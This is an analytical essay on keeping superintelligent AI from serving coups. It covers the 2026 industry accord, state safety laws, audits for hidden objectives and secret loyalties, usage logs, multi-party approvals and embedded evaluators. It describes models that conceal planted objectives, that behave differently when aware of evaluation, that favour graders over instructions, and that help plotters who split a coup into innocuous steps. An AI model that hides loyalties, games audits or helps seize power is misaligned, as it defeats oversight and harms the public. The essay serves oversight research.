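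The Accord's title suggests more than its terms contain. On the day of the Accord, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). "Super Intelligence" in the title can therefore mean the AI that companies already sell, so the title is not evidence that the signatories were thinking about systems far more capable than people.

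The Super Intelligence Accord requires four layers of controls (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026), but companies put their own controls in place (Hindustan Times, *Self-policing, internal checks*, 2026). Because the Accord is only "morally binding", a company that breaks its word may damage its reputation but would not lose a lawsuit over it. The Accord creates no legally binding rules, though it leaves room for later federal legislation (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026).

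The auditors' task is the term most relevant to who commands an aligned system. They will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to the Straits Times, which cites the text that Trump posted. A superintelligence that helped its developer's chief executive take over a government would pass that test if its designers had intended it to obey the chief executive. The companies also promised to work to stop their tools from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways", which does not rule out an intended attack. Both terms address misalignment and accidents, but neither limits what designers may intend their systems to do.

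The Straits Times' account mentions no duty to publish the audits or send them to an official. If they go only to the company's board, the board decides when the public learns of a problem. A board is a reasonable check on engineers, and perhaps on a chief executive acting alone, but a poor one on problems it helped cause.

The president would be the obvious person to hold the companies to their word. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it. The administration also has reasons to be lenient. AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with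 Trump, and Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million. The donations don't show that anyone bought a weak agreement, but a recipient of the companies' money is not independent enough to hold them to their promises.

The government's framework for examining unreleased models has a different weakness, which is its secrecy. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent three weeks before the signing, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it. Outsiders can at least quote the Accord back to a company, but they cannot tell whether a company has kept to the framework's terms without seeing them.

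### Promises with a law behind them

California's SB 53 turns some promises into legal duties. A large developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes, or the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, described in *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

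| Law | Takes effect | What it adds to a published framework |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Duty to follow the framework, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

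These laws punish broken promises much more readily than withdrawn ones. Under SB 53, a developer may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. So a developer could promise in its framework to pause, delete the promise a year later and break no law. The requirement to explain the change is still useful because it keeps the company from changing its policy quietly.

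Developers can also decide which promises the law will cover. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy. This is a sensible way to keep experimental ideas out of court, but readers have to check which document contains a promise to know whether an attorney general could enforce it.

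Even when a duty is legally binding, a company that drafted it can later benefit from its vague wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if such a model could also act independently for long periods, and that the framework was ambiguous on this point. Still, the Midas Project had a published text to cite and an official to complain to, neither of which the superalignment team had when it asked for its computing power.

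AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises a federal proposal that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator. The proposal had not become law by July 2026. If Congress adopted it, developers' frameworks might become voluntary again.

### What the surviving promises had in common

A promise could plausibly last because it is precise, is held by an outside party, requires little sacrifice, or is legally binding. The cases give some support to each explanation but don't cleanly test any of them.

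| Promise | Could outsiders check it? | Who outside could enforce it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will assist a rival close to AGI | No | Nobody | Never invoked |
| OpenAI will cap investors' returns | Yes | Attorneys general, who did not insist | Removed |
| OpenAI's nonprofit will keep control | Mostly | Attorneys general | Kept in a new form |
| OpenAI will give alignment a fifth of its 2023 computing power | No | Nobody | Reportedly unmet |
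| Anthropic will pause if protections fall behind | Partly | Nobody | Withdrawn |
| Anthropic will not sell Claude for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons | Partly | Nobody | Kept at high cost |

Three of the five promises with an outcome failed, but this table is not a sound basis for estimating a failure rate. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%. They are not a random sample, because journalists write about broken promises far more often than kept ones. They also come from only two companies, whose leaders faced the same competitors in the same years.

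Precise wording made failures easier to see but did little to prevent them. OpenAI's cap of 100 times was the most exact promise in the table, and the company removed it openly. Because Anthropic's policy set a deadline, the company could admit that an evaluation was three days late. The promise to assist a rival is the only one that nobody can say has failed, but it is also the vaguest, so this is little evidence that it has worked.

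The nonprofit's continued control of OpenAI is the clearest example of an outside party successfully holding a developer to a promise. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could take the company to court under charity law, so the case doesn't show whether an outside party without legal power would have succeeded. It does show that outside parties protect only the promises they insist on, since the same officials let OpenAI drop its cap on investors' profits.

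The burden of keeping a promise explains much of whether developers kept it, but not all. All 16 companies kept the cheap and profitable promise to report what their models could do, and Anthropic dropped a promise to pause that might have lost it the lead. But rewards for outsiders who find flaws are also cheap, and Wang and colleagues found no evidence of such a scheme covering AI at half of the companies. Anthropic also kept its two military prohibitions, even though they were very expensive. Its leaders may have cared more about those limits. They may also have seen that giving way in public, under threat, would lose them the trust of their staff.

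Promises with legal force have the best prospects but the shortest record. SB 53 has been in effect for less than a year, and its maximum penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, since the threshold for counting as large is $500 million. But the requirement that developers follow their published frameworks may cover more than the catastrophes the law lists. If a developer wrote into its framework that no single person may command its most capable model, California's attorney general might be able to sue if somebody did. No developer is known to have added such a rule. Adding one would place little burden on a company, which could later delete it, but only by publishing the deletion and giving a reason.

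## Safeguards a developer can build and outsiders can check

A rule that nobody may command a superintelligence alone has no effect until engineers build a way to enforce it. In its report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought recommends measures that a developer could start on now, whoever ends up governing the system. They include rules built into the model, searches for secret loyalties, records of use, shared access and outside scrutiny. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these measures, but expects removal to be harder once a measure is running, costs little and is useful to other powerful people.

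### Rules against helping anyone seize power

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that coups have needed. Claude must never help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, its military or its economy. Anthropic intends this prohibition for flagrant cases. In less obvious ones, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still check them, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic also considers it illegitimate to put hidden loyalties into AI systems, so Claude should refuse to help put them into its own successor. Abiri observes that the constitution encourages such refusals, comparing Claude to a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters.

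OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The September 2025 version listed persecution and mass surveillance among the harms that the models should never facilitate. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI opposed AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few". In October 2026, it reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the change, makes faithfulness the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and should normally treat instructions as the clearest sign of what that is.

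The values of harm minimisation and human agency would both count against helping with a coup. But a model that relies on general values has to work out that they apply to a request, whereas Claude has a prohibition that names the act. Anthropic also lists itself among the parties Claude should refuse, while OpenAI presents itself as the party that sets the boundaries. OpenAI relies more on values because capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. That is a fair point about coups too, since no list could cover every way of staging one.

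Both texts limit what anyone may instruct a model to do, including the people with the most authority over it. Outsiders can read the texts and try forbidden requests on public models, but not on models that stay inside the company. Anthropic also acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution.

A written rule also differs from what a model learns. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a grader scores its answers. As this training went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. Such a model would be as unreliable at following a rule against plots as at helping a plotter.

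*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, tested how readily models refuse. People reported die rolls for money through an agent, which was either another person or a language model. Human agents often refused to lie outright, even when they would have profited from it, while the models usually obeyed. The most effective safeguard the researchers tried was an explicit ban on the particular form of cheating, placed in the user's own request. This gives some support to prohibitions that name the act. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the stakes were far lower than in a coup.

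Testing whether a model would help with a coup is harder because much of the work looks innocent. Forethought points out that some of it resembles ordinary lobbying, and that searching for weaknesses in an army's computers is also the first step in repairing them. It therefore wants several independent groups to test models in a very wide range of situations. A model that refuses most obvious requests ("help me overthrow the government") might still help a plotter who divides the work into dull tasks.

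### When the developer rewrites the rule

Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution and can rewrite it. The constitution protects Anthropic's ability to change Claude by making it Claude's highest priority not to undermine legitimate human efforts to correct, retrain or shut it down. If Claude has strong evidence of extreme misconduct by Anthropic's leadership, it should stop helping, but it still should not lie, sabotage their work or resist retraining. A chief executive could therefore respond to Claude's refusal by having engineers train a version that obeys.

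That is probably the right choice for now. A model that could defeat its developer's corrections would be very dangerous if its judgement were faulty, and nobody can yet test its judgement well enough to rely on it. But this choice means the rule restrains the developer's leaders only while something outside the model stops them from changing the rule.

In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz thinks it is obviously too early to make the constitution hard to amend, because it is at best a second draft on some of the hardest questions people have faced. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, object that calling the document a constitution can obscure who holds the power to shape the model. Anthropic could meet both concerns by making only the few sentences that restrain its own leaders hard to change. Changing them could require, say, 60 days' public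 notice and the consent of a body outside management, while Anthropic could still freely revise the guidance on matters such as medical advice or fiction.

Outsiders would then need to know that the company is running the model it trained on the published text. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of the model's weights immediately after training. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from all the numbers in the model, and changing any of them will almost certainly produce a different code. If several organisations keep a copy of the code, they can check later whether anyone has altered the model. They could not learn from this check what had changed or why, or whether the company was also running a second model elsewhere.

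### When the model refuses its own government

Suppose a president declares an emergency and orders a military model to take several television stations off the air, and the model classifies the order as illegitimate and refuses. The safeguard has worked if the president is staging a coup, but if the legislature passed a valid emergency law that morning, a company's rule has overridden an elected government. Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives would then be stronger than it was against Anthropic's contract terms, because the refusal would come mid-operation.

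The comparison with a soldier is only partly reassuring. Soldiers decide individually, so if most of them consider an order lawful, it will be carried out even if some refuse. Copies of the same model have the same training and would probably all refuse or all obey. If most of an army ran on that model, its refusal would block the order, and any mistake it made would be repeated across the army at once.

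Forethought proposes a remedy for military systems that relies less on the model's opinion of the government. Orders would pass through several officials in the normal chain of command or need approval from several senior officials, possibly with a judge able to veto the orders. The model would then mainly have to check who had approved the order. In the example, it would take the stations off the air once the required people had signed. The legislature could decide who those people were, which would return the decision to where it belongs under the argument from legitimacy.

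This doesn't help if everyone whose approval is required has joined the plot. A narrow ban on the model helping with flagrant coups would still be useful then, as a last resort that it should almost never need. The developer should publish the ban before a government buys the model, so that the government can accept it, choose another supplier or pass a law with different terms. If the developer secretly trained the model to refuse, the refusal would resemble a secret loyalty, however good its purpose, and would justify the Pentagon's fear of software that fails because of its maker's private wishes.

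### Searching for a secret loyalty

A model with a secret loyalty might pass every test of its published rules, because behaving well under test would help it hide the loyalty. The loyalty would also let somebody command the model without appearing on any list of accounts. In an alignment audit, auditors look for such hidden objectives directly. Forethought wants them to see the model's internal workings, its training data, the code that trained it, the history of changes to that code and other logs. Whoever planted a loyalty may have left traces there that are much easier to find than anything in the model's answers.

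In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators can find an objective that a model conceals. They trained a model to give whatever answers it believed the scoring system in its training would rate highly, whether or not users wanted them, and not to reveal that it was doing so. For example, it had learned that the system gave recipes higher scores if they included chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model requests and read its replies, did not.

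The result supports Forethought's demand for deep access, but one failed team is little evidence, since that team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. The planted objective affected recipes and many other ordinary answers, so auditors had plenty of odd behaviour to follow up. A loyalty that mattered only during a constitutional crisis might cause no odd behaviour in everyday use.

Researchers have since tried to automate the search. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an AI investigator working alone on the same model found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. When the researchers ran many investigations in parallel and pooled the findings, the figure rose to 42%. If three organisations each had a 42% chance of success and worked independently, at least one would succeed about 80% of the time. They would probably share tools and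 therefore blind spots, so the actual figure would be lower.

*AuditBench* (2026) extends the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. One is a secret geopolitical loyalty, which is closer to the danger in question. The models do not disclose their hidden behaviour when asked directly. An automated investigator's success rate depended greatly on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and stronger training against disclosure made the audit harder. Tools that worked well alone often failed to help the investigator. An audit that does well on models corrupted in ways its designers know can therefore do much worse on a model corrupted differently.

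All these experiments are limited because people planted the objectives in models less capable than the auditors, and the researchers knew the right answer, so they could tell when an auditor had missed it. A superintelligence might get its loyalty from an earlier AI system that understood the auditors' methods better than they did. It might also recognise that it was being audited, and Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight already affects their behaviour. A clean result for a superintelligence would therefore show only that auditors had found no loyalty using known methods, not that none existed. Finding a loyalty would still be useful, because auditors could often confirm it by tracing it back to the data or code that produced it.

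Because detection is so uncertain, Forethought also wants developers to make a loyalty harder to plant. Different teams would control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work, and several people would review every piece of code. A separate team would try to plant a loyalty under realistic conditions and report how far it got. An outside auditor could check that these precautions existed at the time of the audit, but the developer could later merge the teams or retrain the model. The fingerprint could also be used to detect retraining.

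### Records of use and second approvals

Besides auditing the model, a developer can record what people do with it. A useful record would show who gave each order, which version of the model they used, how much computing power it took and what the model produced. Forethought wants reviewers to look for patterns over many sessions and to know each user's role. An engineer on the security team who asks about weaknesses in military networks may just be doing their job, but reviewers should follow up if the same requests come from the chief executive's private account.

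Records make imperfect rules in the model much more useful. Suppose a model refuses 99% of requests for help with one step of a coup, and each attempt is independent. Someone who can try 500 times unnoticed has a better than 99% chance of getting help at least once. If a reviewer cuts off their access after the tenth attempt, the chance falls to about 10%.

Some uses are too dangerous to review only afterwards, such as uses of helpful-only variants, which lack the usual safeguards. Forethought suggests that developers restrict these variants to a system that logs every use, require several people to approve each use, or avoid training them. Developers could also require this approval for large training runs and changes to the system prompt. This would limit who can instruct the model and change its rules.

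Forethought stresses that the security has to hold against the most senior insiders. A chief executive who can dismiss both people who must approve a request effectively controls both approvals. A better arrangement might give one approval to someone the chief executive cannot dismiss, such as a nonprofit board member or an outside evaluator.

Accounts and passwords do not prevent misuse through retraining. Technical staff often retrain models slightly for their research, and any such retraining could produce a version that no longer follows the rules. Requiring two people to approve every small experiment would badly slow a company's research, and staff would soon approve requests without reading them. Forethought says that preventing this kind of misuse needs more research. In the meantime, a developer could require approval only for jobs that use more than a certain amount of computing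 power, though this would miss small jobs.

Outsiders can use a developer's records as a check only if they can trust them. The developer could send copies to an independent body as the system creates them, so that deleting an entry would create a mismatch. It could keep commercially sensitive details encrypted until an investigator had grounds to open them. Neither step would catch an unlogged request, so somebody must also compare the log with the computing power the company's machines actually used. If the log shows models using 70% of the chips but the electricity bill implies 95%, somebody should explain the difference.

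Forethought also proposes that AI systems alert independent parties when somebody asks for help with a coup. This could work where there are no longer human colleagues who might leak the plan. It would also produce false alarms about novelists, historians and officials planning exercises, so a person should probably review each alert before anyone acts on it. A developer can switch off the alerts as easily as the logs. Outsiders can't see most changes inside a company, but if they receive a daily transmission, they can see when it is interrupted.

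### Sharing the strongest models

If only five executives can use a superintelligence, nobody else has comparable help in working out what they are doing. Forethought therefore proposes that developers share the system's general intellectual and strategic abilities with the public where this is safe. Where it isn't, they would share them with many people in the company, with auditors and oversight bodies, and with both the executive branch and the legislature. They would also give information to representatives of all the major parties, since a president's own party may be reluctant to investigate.

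The sharing need not cover every ability. A member of a legislative committee does not need help designing a virus, but could use a very capable adviser to find a loophole in an emergency decree or to examine a developer's accounts. Forethought proposes that developers, before releasing hacking abilities widely, use them under close supervision to strengthen the defences of governments, essential infrastructure and AI companies.

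Access to the same AI can still be very unequal if some users can run far more copies than others. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could probably run millions or even billions of copies of an AI that matches top human experts. A parliamentary office with 50 accounts could do far less than an executive with a million copies. A pledge to share access should therefore specify how much computing power will be shared, as well as who will receive it.

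Recipients can easily verify that they have an account, but verifying that it gives them the best model is harder. A developer could keep a stronger version for itself or quietly send recipients' difficult questions to a weaker one. An evaluator inside the company could run the same problems on the internal model and the committee's model, and report any large difference. The comparison would also reveal a new internal model that the developer had not yet offered to anyone.

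The developer can withdraw access at any time by closing the accounts, unless a contract or law prevents it. Handing over the weights would be much harder to reverse, but it would let each recipient remove the safeguards and create more places from which the model could be stolen. Forethought recommends that armies buy and develop military AI using systems from several independent developers, so that one corrupted supplier does not control everything. This works only if the suppliers really are independent. If three of them used the same company's model to write their code, a secret loyalty could pass from it into all three suppliers' systems.

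### Outside evaluators inside the company

Someone has to check that the logs, audits and approvals are still in place between official visits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model, shortly before release, come too late for this. Some of the worst dangers may arise while the company is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. An evaluator who works on site can see both the model and the procedures.

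In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun work. Anthropic says the aim is for evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out many of the terms.

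| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff in Anthropic's offices | Six Apollo staff for four months; Transluce staff for six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, data and records for each assessment; more on request if OpenAI agrees |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them | Apollo and Transluce publish reports, but Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
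| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within agreed categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information |
| What evaluators may say about redactions | Whether they happened and whether important findings depended on them | How they affected the conclusions |

Anthropic's terms give considerably better access than OpenAI's. Altman promised access comparable to an employee's in September, but Transluce says it does not have this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and the choice of partners, but notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains that none of the assessors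 can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The rules on conversations with employees matter most for questions about power. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, its assessors must inform OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, though they can ask to add people to the list. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These rules protect the company from gossip and misunderstandings. They would also deter an engineer who suspected the chief executive of planting a secret loyalty, because the company would learn of the conversation before the engineer could explain the suspicion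 to an assessor.

OpenAI's arrangement has an advantage that its critics may undervalue: secret evidence can reach people with some power to act on it, even if the public never sees it. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can halt the release of a model. Transluce can also appeal to the committee in disputes about access or redaction. How well this works depends largely on whether the committee is willing to confront the company's managers.

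METR's first results from Anthropic show how a right to publish can be limited in practice. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

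Anthropic removed nothing from an earlier and much lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although the terms let it veto publication altogether. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report. Evaluators who see more secrets will have more to leave out, so a heavily redacted report can come from better access, though readers still have to take more of it on trust.

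METR has used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that publicly contradicts a developer is more valuable than one that only confirms the developer's claims. But one disagreement about a threshold doesn't show what would happen if METR accused Anthropic's leaders of misusing a model.

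None of the assignments published so far covers who may command the strongest model. Apollo is checking whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and Transluce is studying tests for deception and manipulation. Apollo's work might reveal a secret loyalty that a rogue employee had planted, but it might miss one that the company's leaders had ordered, because the model would then be doing what some of its developers intended. To fill this gap, evaluators could list everyone who can change the system prompt, start a large training run or use a helpful-only variant, and then try to do each of these things with one fewer approval than required.

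It is also difficult to keep evaluators independent of the developers they assess. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role is closer to contract work than to outside assessment, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

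A developer can end embedded evaluation by letting the agreement expire. Transluce's six-week pilot with OpenAI begins in early December and will end by mid-January 2027. The two organizations intend to follow it with a fuller assessment early that year, but have not settled the details. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. A law along those lines could give evaluators a right to stay after finding something the company would prefer them not to publish.
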